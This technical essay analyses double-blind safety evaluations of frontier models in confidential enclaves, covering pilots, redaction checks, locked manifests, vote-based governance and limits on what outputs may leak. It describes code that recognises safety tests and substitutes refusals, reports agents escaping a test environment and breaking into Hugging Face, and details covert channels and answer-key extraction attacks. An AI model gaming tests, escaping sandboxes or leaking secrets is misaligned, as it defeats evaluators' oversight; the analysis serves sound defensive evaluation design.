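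Earlier design work for OpenMined ran into the same difficulty. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study in a designer's portfolio, draws on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with nonprofits, AI labs, policy advisers and academics. The participants were keen on enclaves, but the designer found that the technology did little to help institutions interpret its guarantees or negotiate over them. Collaborations struggled even when the protections worked, because governance took a lot of effort and people were unsure how the system would enforce a policy.

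This is fairly weak evidence. The designer was describing their own work and doesn't say how many people took part. The work also fed into the 2024 pilot, so the two aren't independent evidence. Still, the complaint is believable, and the prototypes show what might help. One was a voting page where each party could read the purpose and conditions of a request, discuss it in a chat and vote yes or no. Another gave staff without technical training a simplified view of how a computation would affect their data. The simplified view seems more useful, because the person with the authority to release a model's weights may well be a lawyer or an executive who doesn't read Python.

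I doubt that a lock icon would be enough for two organisations to approve a computation. A browser runs the same checks on every website, confirming that the connection is encrypted and the certificate matches the address. Software could summarise an attestation in a similar way, by confirming that the chip is genuine, the measurements match and debugging is off. But it couldn't determine whether test code returns too much information, because that depends on what the two organisations want to keep secret. An icon might do harm if reviewers took it as a reason not to read the code.

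### Code that one side will not show

In 2024, both reviewers could read everything, including the model's architecture. A developer with a commercial model would not allow this, because its inference code contains trade secrets. The evaluator may also want to hide how it grades the answers. Each side would then have to approve code it cannot read.

Trask and colleagues propose to solve this with redaction. They argue that every program consists of functions, which consist of smaller functions, and that these eventually become too simple to contain anyone's secrets. A language model's code might be proprietary because of how the developer combines its steps, but the individual steps are calls to public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, for operations like adding two arrays of numbers.

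The developer can black out the sensitive parts of its code before the evaluator reviews it. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an allow-list. The list contains local computations and excludes any function that could send data out of the enclave or write data somewhere from which it would leave. The evaluator receives the redacted code with an attestation that the hidden parts passed this check.

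Let $C(f)$ be the set of library functions that the hidden code $f$ calls, and let $L$ be the allow-list. The tool checks that

$$C(f) \subseteq L$$

If no function in $L$ can send data out, then $f$ can't either, however it combines them. So the evaluator has to examine $L$, which is public, but doesn't need to read $f$.

This only works if the list is right and the tool catches every call. Large libraries contain unsafe functions that look harmless, such as PyTorch's function for loading a saved model, which can in some settings run code embedded in the file. Python also lets a program build a function's name as text while it runs, and a tool that only reads the source would miss such a call. The tool therefore has to restrict how the hidden code is written as well as which functions it calls.

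The allow-list protects the evaluator's prompts, but it doesn't ensure that the score is honest, because even a perfect check doesn't show what the hidden code computes. Addition and multiplication are enough to build a neural network, including one that recognises safety tests and replaces the model's answer with a polite refusal. Such a filter would pass the check because it sends nothing out. This is the Volkswagen problem again, except that the developer doesn't need to see the prompts beforehand and only needs a rough idea of what safety tests look like.

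The method is weaker still when the evaluator is the one hiding code. Trask and colleagues would allow this if the code used only functions that neither reach the network nor leak intellectual property. If none of the functions can send data over the network, code built from them can't either. But functions that leak nothing individually can still leak intellectual property when combined. Code that can read the weights and return some numbers could use plain arithmetic to copy the weights into those numbers, and each step would look harmless. The developer therefore has to limit what the hidden code can read or control what it returns.

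Limiting what the code reads is easy when a test needs only the model's replies, because the code never has to touch the weights. It is much harder when an evaluator wants to study the model's internals. Trask and colleagues report that some evaluators now receive the weights directly for certain evaluations, including those that probe a model's internal activations or try to steer them. Neither pilot tried to study a model's internals. After the 2024 pilot, OpenMined was working on "deferred execution", in which a researcher writes instructions without seeing the model's architecture and the enclave later applies them to the real model. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still listed this as future work.

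### The double-blind pilots of 2026

On August 27, 2026, Isaac and colleagues announced the first evaluations with real secrets on both sides. Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The first was AVERI, a US nonprofit that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal", according to *The Launch of AVERI* by its co-founder Brundage. AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts, which try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

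The MLCommons prompts come from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The pilot used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within its own working groups. Leaking them would have done real damage, unlike leaking the five rows of CAMEL-bio.

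According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI encrypted the prompts it used and decrypted the responses. The table compares AVERI's run with the 2024 pilot.

| | 2024 pilot | AVERI's run in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (private weights) |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Selection from AILuminate's private reserve |
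| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Processor and GPU | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 | Intel TDX, NVIDIA H100 |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Code open to review | All of it | All but some of Google's |
| Who received the results | The researcher who started the run | AVERI, whose staff graded the responses |
| Published duration | 28 min 3 s | None |

In Trask and colleagues' diagram of their general framework, the enclave sends only aggregate metrics to the evaluator. But AVERI's staff graded the outputs themselves, so individual responses must have left the enclave. MLCommons normally grades AILuminate with a set of specially tuned models. Running those models in the enclave alongside Gemini would have meant more code to review and more demand on a single GPU. Releasing the responses was simpler and probably did Google little harm, since a company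 that sells access to a model shows its responses to customers all the time. But a developer who had seen only the diagram might think it was agreeing to release an average score rather than individual responses.

Google DeepMind and OpenMined call these the world's first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Those qualifications matter because parts of the arrangement had precedents. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had worked with OpenMined to run custom safety evaluations on a non-public language model through PySyft. Trask and colleagues also mention MedPerf, a medical project that evaluated encrypted imaging models in Google's Confidential Space. The 2026 pilots were new in combining a large developer's private language model with another party's private test.

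### How strong the guarantee was

Trask and colleagues claim "cryptographic guarantees" that the evaluator's prompts do not reach the model's owner. Encryption protected the prompts on their way to the enclave and in its memory. Inside the enclave, though, the prompts had to pass in readable form through Google's software for running Gemini, so their secrecy there depended on what that software did.

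The redaction method was meant to cover this case, but the pilot could not fully apply it. Gemini's code uses some proprietary functions, and the team judged that replacing them all would take too much engineering. Some of the code was therefore neither open to inspection nor limited to an allow-list. AVERI also had no independent check of the rest of the machine, because the pilot relied on Google for the attestation and the operating system's builds. In the 2024 pilot, which had nothing to protect, two companies that didn't own the model handled the attestation.

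How much this matters depends on whether the concern is an accidental leak or deliberate theft. An enclave makes an accidental leak through a forgotten log much less likely. It encrypts even the files it writes to disk, with keys that exist only in its protected memory, so the log becomes unreadable when the machine shuts down. The remaining danger is that the closed code sends data over the network. Trask and colleagues don't describe what prevented this in the pilot, though they say that software in an enclave should have its outbound messaging removed or restricted.

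Theft would have required someone at Google to hide a leak in the closed code or falsify the attestation. I think this is very unlikely, because it would be a serious fraud by a company with a lot to lose. But AVERI would have had little chance of detecting it, and a guarantee that depends on Google's good behaviour is not really cryptographic. The design that Trask and colleagues describe comes closer to a cryptographic guarantee than the run they carried out.

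Outsiders can't learn much from the results. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for their findings, but it contains no scores, timings or prompt count, so readers can't tell whether the model behaved in the enclave as it does for ordinary customers. The stated overhead of less than 5% comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post, not from the pilot. The figure is plausible because Rajore and colleagues measured about 1% on a smaller model, but it remains untested for Gemini.

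The published accounts also come from people with a stake in the pilots. Fifteen of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined. The others belong to OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute. OpenMined says that AVERI and MLCommons, which both took part, have each published their own posts. It also names Google among PySyft's early funders. None of this suggests that the accounts are wrong, but a security firm with no role in the pilot could settle more than another participant's post by examining the configuration and publishing its findings.

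### What approval costs

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, not computing overhead. They want standard procedures to reduce this work to almost nothing.

Reviews of comparable systems give an idea of how much work remains. NCC Group (2025) assessed Private AI Compute, another Google system for running AI models on protected servers. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the assessment over several months. One stage, which included reviews of the cryptography, the network restrictions and the source code of one server, took 44 person-days. Preparing a public summary took another 15. The same firm's review of Confidential Space took 34 person-days.

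No evaluator could repeat such a review for every test, and with PySyft's division between platform and test code it wouldn't have to. If reviewing the platform costs $F$, the parties use it for $N$ runs, and approving the code and terms of each run costs $r$, then the average cost of approval is

$$c = \frac{F}{N} + r$$

If $F$ is 100 person-days and the platform is used for four runs, each run's share is 25 person-days, on top of the time needed to review the test itself. Over 200 runs, the share falls to half a person-day. Many evaluators using one platform could therefore justify a much more careful review than any of them could alone. The saving shrinks whenever the platform changes, because somebody has to review the new version.

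The parties can also lower $r$ by keeping the test code fixed. If the same evaluation program runs every month with new prompts and a new model, the reviewers can read it once and afterwards only confirm that its hash is unchanged. A standing legal agreement would also save time. But each new kind of test would still need a full review, which takes time from both the evaluator and the developer who has to approve it. If familiar tests are quick to approve, developers could become less willing to spend time on unfamiliar ones, which are often the reason for bringing in an outsider.

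## Rules fixed at launch and rules changed by vote

PySyft runs a test only after both owners have signed the code, but someone may later want to change that rule. The regulator may ask for a vote, the evaluator may decide that it needs every reply as well as the score, or somebody may find a flaw in the enclave's software. If the parties settle such a question while the weights and prompts are inside the enclave, the party that is overruled may have its confidential data exposed.

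One way to prevent this is to fix the rules before any secret arrives, so nobody can change them during the run. The alternative is to let the parties change the rules by vote, which is riskier for the owners but makes it possible to repair a service while it runs.

### A manifest that nobody can edit

An ordinary enclave keeps the host out but treats everything inside as one trusted program. Thijsman and colleagues designed their two-way confidential VM (2cVM) for parties who also distrust each other, so it runs each party's program in its own sandbox inside the enclave. The prototype uses WebAssembly, a format for portable programs that can't open a file or a network connection unless the system around them grants access.

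The parties negotiate these grants beforehand and write them into a manifest. For our evaluation, it might contain the following:

| Part of the manifest | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participants | Developer, evaluator, regulator |
| Programs | The developer's inference program, the evaluator's grading program |
| Connections | The grading program sends prompts to the inference program and receives replies |
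| Data | Weights (developer), prompts (evaluator) |
| Access | The inference program reads the weights, the grading program reads the prompts |
| Outputs | Scores from the grading program, one copy each for the evaluator and the regulator |

A run has five steps:

1. Lock. One organisation sends the manifest to the attestation agent, a program inside the enclave that controls the rest. The agent refuses any second manifest, and nobody can change the first without resetting the machine.
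2. Attest. Each party sends a nonce and receives the chip's report together with a signed copy of the manifest. The report covers the agent's code and public key, and the agent signs the manifest with the matching private key. Each party checks that this is the manifest it negotiated.
3. Submit. The parties send their programs and data. The agent quarantines each program, compares the access it requests with the manifest, and discards the program if they differ.
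4. Run. The computation starts automatically when the last submission arrives.
5. Retrieve. The agent gives each party only the outputs that the manifest assigns to it. All the files are in memory, so they disappear when the machine shuts down.

A party gains no advantage by locking the manifest first. If the developer locked a version that sent the prompts to the developer, the evaluator would notice during attestation, before sending anything.

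The agent checks what a program can reach, so it can confirm that the program has no network connection without anyone reading the code. This is another way to handle inference code that the developer won't show. PySyft's redaction tool has to find every dangerous call in the source code, while a sandbox blocks such calls when the program makes them. The evaluator still can't tell whether the hidden code returns the model's real outputs.

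### What the sandbox costs and what it misses

Thijsman and colleagues measured the two layers of protection separately and together. The table gives the extra time compared with an unprotected machine.

| Workload | Hardware protection only | Sandbox only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a matrix by a vector | 0.8% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Database inserts and lookups | about 3% | about 2× as long | about 2× as long |
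| Full database scans | about 3% | about 1.5× as long | about 1.5× as long |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 20.4% | 12.1% | 14.4% |

How much the sandbox slows a program depends mostly on how the program uses memory. Reading memory in sequence was as fast in the sandbox as outside it, which is why Thijsman and colleagues describe the overhead as ranging from negligible to about double. But in a test that only jumped around a large area of memory, each access took about 13 times as long as it did outside the sandbox.

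The digit recogniser comes closest to an AI evaluation, but its 14.4% figure makes the design look slightly better than it is. WebAssembly requires exact, repeatable arithmetic, which rules out some common optimisations. An optimised version took 1.28 seconds on an unprotected machine, against 2.75 seconds in the 2cVM, so a program that relies on those optimisations would take more than twice as long there.

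These figures don't predict the overhead for a large language model, because the prototype runs only on a CPU and the tests used one or two cores and at most 4 gigabytes of memory. Porting a developer's software would also be hard, because WebAssembly's support for this kind of component is strongest for languages such as Rust and C and more limited for higher-level ones.

The prototype also doesn't verify participants' identities. The agent accepts whatever identifier a participant sends with its request, and the connection is unencrypted. Anyone who could reach the machine and knew the evaluator's identifier could submit false prompts in its name or collect its scores. Thijsman and colleagues left out identity checks for simplicity and say that a production system would need them.

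More fundamentally, the manifest controls which channels exist but not what they carry. If the developer negotiates a copy of the model's replies, its inference program could hide the prompts in those replies, and the agent would deliver the replies as agreed. Even without such a copy, the program could leak the prompts by slowing down and speeding up in a pattern that the host can observe from outside. Thijsman and colleagues list such timing signals as future work.

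The prototype's code is public, but a European patent application on the architecture is pending, so an organisation building on the design might eventually need a licence.

### Rules that members can vote to change

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software for services that several organisations share. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) explains that such services have to stay available while people replace machines, update code and add users. A service that could never change would soon stop working, so CCF lets a service's members approve changes while it runs.

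A CCF service runs in enclaves on several machines, each with a copy of an append-only ledger. Members govern the service, while operators run the machines and may have no vote. Any member can submit a signed proposal listing actions, such as adding a user or approving a new version of the code. The other members vote with signed ballots.

A ballot is a small program that reads the proposal and returns yes or no. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* includes a ballot that approves a certificate only if it is valid for no more than 365 days. Ballots can also read the current state of the service, and CCF runs all of them again whenever a new one arrives. If the service recorded which secrets it held, a member could therefore write a ballot that approves an update only if that member's secret is absent.

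After each round, CCF passes the results to the constitution, a set of JavaScript functions that the members agreed on at the start. One function counts the votes and another carries out an accepted proposal. CCF stores proposals and ballots in the ledger as plain text, so an auditor can read the history of every decision without decrypting the service's data.

The default constitution requires a strict majority. Members can instead write a constitution that gives some of them more votes, sets different thresholds for different actions, or lets an operator acting alone replace machines. They can amend the constitution later if the current version allows it.

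In Microsoft's sample constitution, any member can veto a proposal by voting against it, but the code accepts a proposal as soon as a majority has voted and nobody has objected. With three members, two yes votes would pass a proposal before the third member could veto it. Requiring a yes from every member would make the veto dependable.

### Who can outvote whom

Suppose a service has $n$ members and a change needs $k$ votes. Any $k$ members can then make the change. To block it, enough members must withhold their votes that fewer than $k$ remain, so the smallest group that can block has

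$$b = n - k + 1$$

members. The two numbers always add up to $n + 1$. Each vote added to protect members from unwanted changes therefore makes it one vote easier to stop the changes they need. For the developer, the evaluator and the regulator, the possibilities are:

| Votes needed | Who can change a rule | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one party | Only all three together |
| 2 | Any two | Any two |
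| 3 | Only all three together | Any one party |

A member that never answers or has lost its signing key blocks a proposal as effectively as one that objects. Howard and colleagues warn that if enough members lose their keys, the service can no longer be governed or recovered after a disaster. If votes must be unanimous, one lost key is enough to prevent any later proposal from passing.

Suppose the three parties must approve patches unanimously, and a researcher publishes a flaw that could expose the enclave's memory. The developer writes a patch and votes for it the same day, and the regulator agrees. The evaluator's only engineer who can review the patch is on leave, so the vulnerable version keeps running with both secrets inside. This delay is unintentional, but a party could also withhold its vote to get better terms on something else.

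To get around this, Microsoft's *Governance* describes making the operator a member who can update the code alone. The operator can then patch a flaw at once, but the other members have to trust it, because an update could contain changes that bypass the constitution. Members don't have to place this trust in an operator who isn't a member, but that operator can't apply security patches.

Requiring two votes out of three also solves the patching problem, since the developer and the regulator could go ahead without the evaluator. But it lets any two parties take the third one's secret. Suppose the developer has stored the key to its weights in the service. The evaluator and the regulator vote to add a new program to the list of approved code, and to admit a machine that runs it. CCF checks the machine's attestation against the list and gives the machine the secret that decrypts the service's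 stored data. The new program can then read the developer's key. The ledger would record the developer's vote against the change, but this wouldn't protect the weights. In Microsoft's worked example of a vote among three members, the change takes effect as soon as the second yes arrives, so the outvoted member has no time to react.

It is tempting to require unanimity for anything that touches a secret and two votes for everything else. This works only if every indirect route to the secret is equally hard. Two members might be able to amend the constitution, install code that ignores it, or expel the third member and then vote unanimously. CCF's recovery procedure opens another route. It splits the key that protects the stored data into shares, so that a set number of members can restore the service after most of its machines fail. Members who pooled enough shares and had a copy of the ledger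 could presumably decrypt the data without an enclave. The real protection is the lowest of these thresholds:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \min(k_{\text{secret}},\ k_{\text{constitution}},\ k_{\text{code}},\ k_{\text{membership}},\ k_{\text{recovery}})$$

A security patch is a code change, and the number of votes needed to approve a good patch would also approve a malicious one. As long as the service holds the secrets, voting thresholds alone therefore can't make patches easy to approve and also keep the secrets safe.

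### Contracts and consent in Azure's clean rooms

Microsoft has used CCF to govern Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a service in which organisations analyse their combined data inside enclaves. Collaborators agree on a contract, and according to Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms Preview*, the governance service checks the contract's conditions before admitting data and keeps a protected audit trail. Thijsman and colleagues write that the underlying specification lists the data sources, the places where results may go, the applications that may run and the outside addresses used for governance and monitoring.

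Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms* states that a query needs approval from everyone whose dataset it uses. This rule suits secrets better than a majority vote, because other members can't outvote an owner about its own data. In our example, the developer and the evaluator would both have to approve a run, but the regulator, who contributes no data, would have no say unless the parties added a separate rule. An owner's right to consent also protects it only if a smaller group can't vote to change how the underlying governance service works.

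These services aren't ready for a confidential evaluation. In June 2026, Microsoft still offered the clean rooms only as a limited preview and told customers not to use them in production or for personal or regulated data. The managed product runs database queries. Customers who want to run a model must apply through a form and wait for Microsoft to contact them.

Microsoft opened the managed version of CCF to customers in November 2023 (*Public Preview*, 2023), but has since deprecated it and will no longer update or support it. The company recommends that customers move to its confidential ledger, a more limited service for tamper-proof records. CCF itself remains open source and runs underneath that ledger, according to Microsoft. A developer and an evaluator could still write their own constitution, but would probably have to run the service themselves or pay someone to do it.

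### The case for and against changeable rules

Thijsman and colleagues criticise the clean rooms because the specification sits in a separate governance service, where participants can amend it by consensus or an administrative vote. In their view, an owner therefore has no definite guarantee of what the room will do once it has the data. A locked manifest gives that guarantee, because the attestation covers it and the agent won't accept another. They also object that the clean room's rules apply only at its perimeter and that the programs inside all appear able to see each other's data.

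The contrast between rules fixed at launch and rules changed by vote is probably less sharp than claimed. *Confidential Container Groups* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues) describes Parma, the design behind Azure's confidential containers. Parma's attestation guarantees a security property for every state the containers can reach. Microsoft's clean rooms run on these containers, so Microsoft also fixes some of their future behaviour at launch. But the guarantee covers only what the containers' own policy contains, and a vote can still change what the governance service approves next.

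Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, another group at Microsoft, make the best argument for changeable rules in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*. They point out that people still find critical vulnerabilities in software years after its release, and that cloud services often change every week. A provider can't wait for every user to review a security patch before installing it. They propose that providers instead record each version in a public ledger before it runs. A malicious update could still get through, but anyone who later suspected one could find it and prove who signed it. They expect the risk of exposure to deter most abuse.

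Their example is a chat service with many users, most of whom could never review its code. An evaluation has two or three parties, who have to review the code anyway. Deterrence is also less useful to the developer, because proof of who leaked its weights wouldn't get them back. The argument about undiscovered flaws applies in both settings, but it matters more the longer the enclave runs. A serious flaw is unlikely to come to light during a three-hour test, but running a service for a year without patches would be reckless.

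Evaluators also have reason to prefer fixed rules during a test, because the second 500 prompts will test a slightly different system if somebody updates the software after the first 500.

### Changes that wait for the next launch

One compromise is to let the parties vote at any time but apply the result only at the next launch, when each owner must release its key again. The 2cVM already allows most of this, because the parties can reset the machine and lock a new manifest. It has no procedure for deciding what the new manifest should contain, but CCF's proposals and ballots could supply one.

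This would stop the hostile majority. The evaluator and the regulator could approve and launch a program that exports the weights, but the developer's conditions for key release would still specify the old program and manifest, so the weights would never enter the new enclave.

When someone discovers a flaw during a run, the host has to stop the machine so that the parties can launch a patched version. The 2cVM can't resume an interrupted run, so the work done so far is lost. For a thousand prompts, this means repeating a few hours of computation, which seems tolerable. Such an interruption would be unacceptable for a service that has to be available every day.

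The evaluator whose engineer is absent could still delay the next run. But both secrets would be back with their owners during the wait, so her absence wouldn't expose anything.

The compromise works only if the owners maintain their own conditions. An owner has to remove the old program from its list after a patch, or the host could launch the vulnerable version and still receive the key. The owner should also pin the exact program instead of trusting a signer. The enclave also must not keep secrets from one launch to the next. An ordinary CCF service doesn't meet this last requirement, because it passes its stored secrets to any newly approved machine.

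Some systems use a delay instead. *Governance Operations* describes how this works on Phala's enclave platform, where every change goes through a proposal, a round of signatures and a waiting period before it takes effect. The wait gives an owner time to object or leave, but leaving helps only if the owner can get its secret out of the enclave. Revoking access goes through the same steps, so a dangerous version could stay approved until the waiting period ends.

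*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes MICA, a design that fixes less at launch. Each program runs in its own enclave, and the attestation covers the permitted connections between enclaves. These connections stay fixed, but trusted programs can update the detailed rules for what passes along them, such as network filters. The parties can manage their programs separately, which is hard when everyone's code runs in one virtual machine, as in the 2cVM. Al Sadi and colleagues report that their Arm prototype takes about 1.5 seconds to load a policy and 0.6 seconds to attest a group of three enclaves.

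With such a design, the evaluator could let the developer patch its inference program between tests without re-reviewing all of it, because the new version would have no more ways to send the prompts out than the old one. MICA doesn't cover timing signals, so a malicious patch could still leak information slowly. The evaluator would also need to know about each patch, since the new version might answer differently from the one it tested.

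## What may leave the enclave

Locking the rules determines who receives the results of a run, but the agreed program can still write a secret into its permitted output, even if the hardware works perfectly. The output policy therefore also has to limit how much detail the results contain.

### Five levels of detail

The table gives the most information that each kind of output could carry if the evaluator's test has 1,000 yes/no questions and the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each. The figures are illustrative and were calculated, not measured. They assume a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a model that represents each token internally as 4,096 16-bit numbers.

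| Output | Most it can carry | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Checking a model against an agreed threshold |
| Number correct | 10 bits | Comparing models or versions |
| Result for each question | 1,000 bits | Finding weak topics and faulty questions |
| Full replies | about 1 megabyte | Grading by people, telling refusal from inability |
| Activations of one layer | about 4 gigabytes | Developing new ways to study a model's internals |

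A regulator that only has to enforce a threshold could manage with the first row, though it would not learn how close the model came to the threshold. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an enclave design for safety benchmarks, is near this end of the table. It publishes benchmark results in a public registry, where users can check that they are dealing with a compliant model.

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities usually want more information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model's written reasoning can help show whether it refused a task or couldn't do it. Activations and gradients allow methods that find behaviour prompting misses, but they also make the model easiest to reverse-engineer.

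How much the extra detail helps depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information they received. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, a common measure of fairness. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was large enough. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs.

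Access to internals mattered more for detecting lies by four language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors with 3,000 replies and no view of the internals averaged 0.90. Auditors with 100 replies and the activations of one layer averaged 0.92, and deeper layers added almost nothing. In a third task, auditors tried to detect a developer who secretly returned the model's response to a different input. Those who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, although this experiment used tiny classifiers with five inputs.

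A finished lie detector could run inside the enclave and release only one verdict per reply. But in the experiment, the detectors' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Someone investigating the drop would want to examine the activations directly, and might have to do so on an open model instead.

### How much an output can reveal

An output of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values. If $S$ is a secret and $Y$ is the output, then

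$$I(S;Y) \leq H(Y) \leq b$$

where $I(S;Y)$ is the information that the output gives about the secret and $H(Y)$ is the information in the output itself. Even a program written to steal the secret can't get more than $b$ bits of it out through $Y$.

Another illustrative calculation suggests that output limits protect weights far better than they protect tests. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up 32 billion bits, or about 4 gigabytes, while the answer key to 1,000 yes/no questions takes up 1,000 bits. A list of 1,000 one-bit results could contain the entire key, but only one part in 32 million of the weights. If each run released only the number of correct answers, copying the weights would take more than 3 billion runs, while copying the key could take as few as about 100.

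The weights are no longer protected at the bottom of the table. The activations of a single layer take up as much space as the weights, so a policy that allows their bulk release permits enough data to leave the enclave to hold a complete copy of the weights.

A small output can also contain a valuable secret. The number of layers in a model fits in a few bits, and 1,000 bits can hold a sentence about how the developer trained it. A thief also doesn't need an exact copy of the weights. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which people trained imitations of a model on its replies, and we can't tell from the limit on bits how good such an imitation could be.

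The two owners can still reduce the risk by sending different results to different people. The evaluator already knows the answer key, so it can receive the result for each question, or the full replies, as AVERI did, without endangering the test. The developer can receive a rounded total.

### Repeated runs and query budgets

Even a rounded total can reveal the answer key if the developer can request it often enough. The developer can make its model answer "no" to every question, note the score, and then change only the first answer to "yes". The score rises if the correct answer is "yes" and falls if it is "no". Repeating this for each question reveals the whole key in about 1,000 runs.

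Tests that score a model's stated probabilities can leak labels much faster. They often use a loss function, a formula that penalises confident mistakes, and its value can have many decimal places. An attack in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) recovered all 25,000 labels of a dataset with 5,000 queries, or five per query.

Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions*, proved that for many common loss functions a single score can reveal the whole answer key. The attacker chooses probabilities so that every possible key produces a different score. Suppose a "yes" on three questions adds 1, 2 and 4 to the total. A total of 5 can then only mean yes, no, yes. The same method works on larger tests with more powers of two. If the owner adds noise of at most $\tau$ to the score, the attacker can still recover the key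 by spacing the possible scores at least $2\tau$ apart. A neural network that looks harmless can carry out the attack.

This is consistent with the limit on bits, because a score that reveals 1,000 answers must have at least 1,000 bits of precision. With ordinary 64-bit scores, revealing them all would take at least 16 runs. Aggarwal and colleagues also use several queries when precision is limited. An output policy that permits "one score" is therefore incomplete unless it also sets how many digits the score may have.

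The policy also needs a query budget. If it allows $R$ runs that each release $b$ bits, the total leak is at most $R \times b$ bits. With 20 runs at 10 bits each, a developer could extract at most 200 bits, a fifth of our evaluator's key. Once the budget is used up, the evaluator can retire the questions and write new ones.

An enclave that deletes everything when it shuts down can't keep count of its runs, so someone else has to. The evaluator could do it by counting how often it releases the key to its prompts. It should count runs by different developers toward a single limit if they might share results. A limit is useful even if everyone is honest, since a developer who sees a score after every change will gradually tune its model to the test.

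### Adding noise to the score

Differential privacy is a way of adding random noise so that no single item has much influence on the published result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of a test that differ in one question. A scoring method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $T$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in T] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in T]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, replacing a question changes the probability of any result by at most about 10%, so a reader can learn little about that question from the result.

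Changing one of $n$ questions can change a model's accuracy by at most $1/n$. A standard method adds noise to the accuracy score from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/(n\varepsilon)$. For 1,000 questions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. This is tolerable because a model that gets 80% right on such a test has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. For a test of 50 difficult tasks, the noise would have a standard deviation of 28 points and the score would be useless.

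The protection also weakens with each run, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. After 20 runs at 0.1 the total is 2, and changing one question could change the probability of a particular series of scores by a factor of about seven. Differential privacy therefore needs a query budget too.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, by Aggarwal and colleagues, names differential privacy as the rigorous defence against the attack it describes, provided that the owner calibrates the noise carefully. It also suggests randomly changing some of the labels or scoring a random subset of unknown size. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, by Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), found that differentially private methods protected the labels in a dataset at least as well as more improvised methods, for the same usefulness. This is a reason not to invent a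 new kind of noise for each test, although the experiments weren't language model evaluations.

Differential privacy seems best suited to publishing average scores on large tests. It can't make a transcript safe, and it can't hide what a test is about, since that is a property of all the questions together. It also doesn't suit protecting the weights, because an evaluation is supposed to show how one particular model behaves, and enough noise to hide which model took the test would also hide the result.

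### People who check results before release

Statistical agencies and health services have long let researchers analyse confidential records in secure research environments. Researchers can't take a result out until trained staff have checked it. The staff look, for example, for table cells that describe only two or three people, and for pairs of tables where subtracting one from the other would single out one person.

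An evaluation could use this practice for outputs that no simple rule covers, such as error messages and written findings. A human checker would notice a private prompt in an error message, but could not see by eye that a program had hidden part of an answer key in the last digits of a score or in its choice of synonyms. Human checks therefore work best when the size of the output is also limited.

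In a double-blind evaluation, it is also hard to choose who checks the model's replies. If the developer's staff check them, they may learn the prompts. If the evaluator's staff check them, they will see any developer secrets in the replies before they can remove them. A third organisation could do the checking, but the developer and the evaluator would both have to trust it with any secrets the replies reveal from either side.

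A developer that checks findings before release can also remove embarrassing ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A fairer rule would let the developer redact only listed kinds of secret, require it to mark each deletion in the published text, and allow an independent person to review each deletion.

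### Agents that need tools and a network

The tests described so far only require the model to answer questions, but many tests of dangerous abilities give it tools and let it act for hours. In a cyberattack test, the model might search the web, install software and try to break into a practice server. Removing these tools would change the result because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model's performance depends heavily on the software around it.

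Every request that leaves the enclave is an output. A web address of 200 characters can carry more than 1,000 bits, enough for the evaluator's whole answer key. Restricting the model to approved pages only partly solves this, because choosing one of 1,024 pages can still convey 10 bits, and the model may make hundreds of requests.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) measured this kind of leak for a model that answers questions from a private database. Someone who saw which records the model opened could pick out a relevant one in 63% of guesses. Making the model read every record in a fixed order reduced this to 5%. But the overhead grew with the size of the database, from 233% for 10 records to 2,567% for 80, so this method is impractical for hiding web searches.

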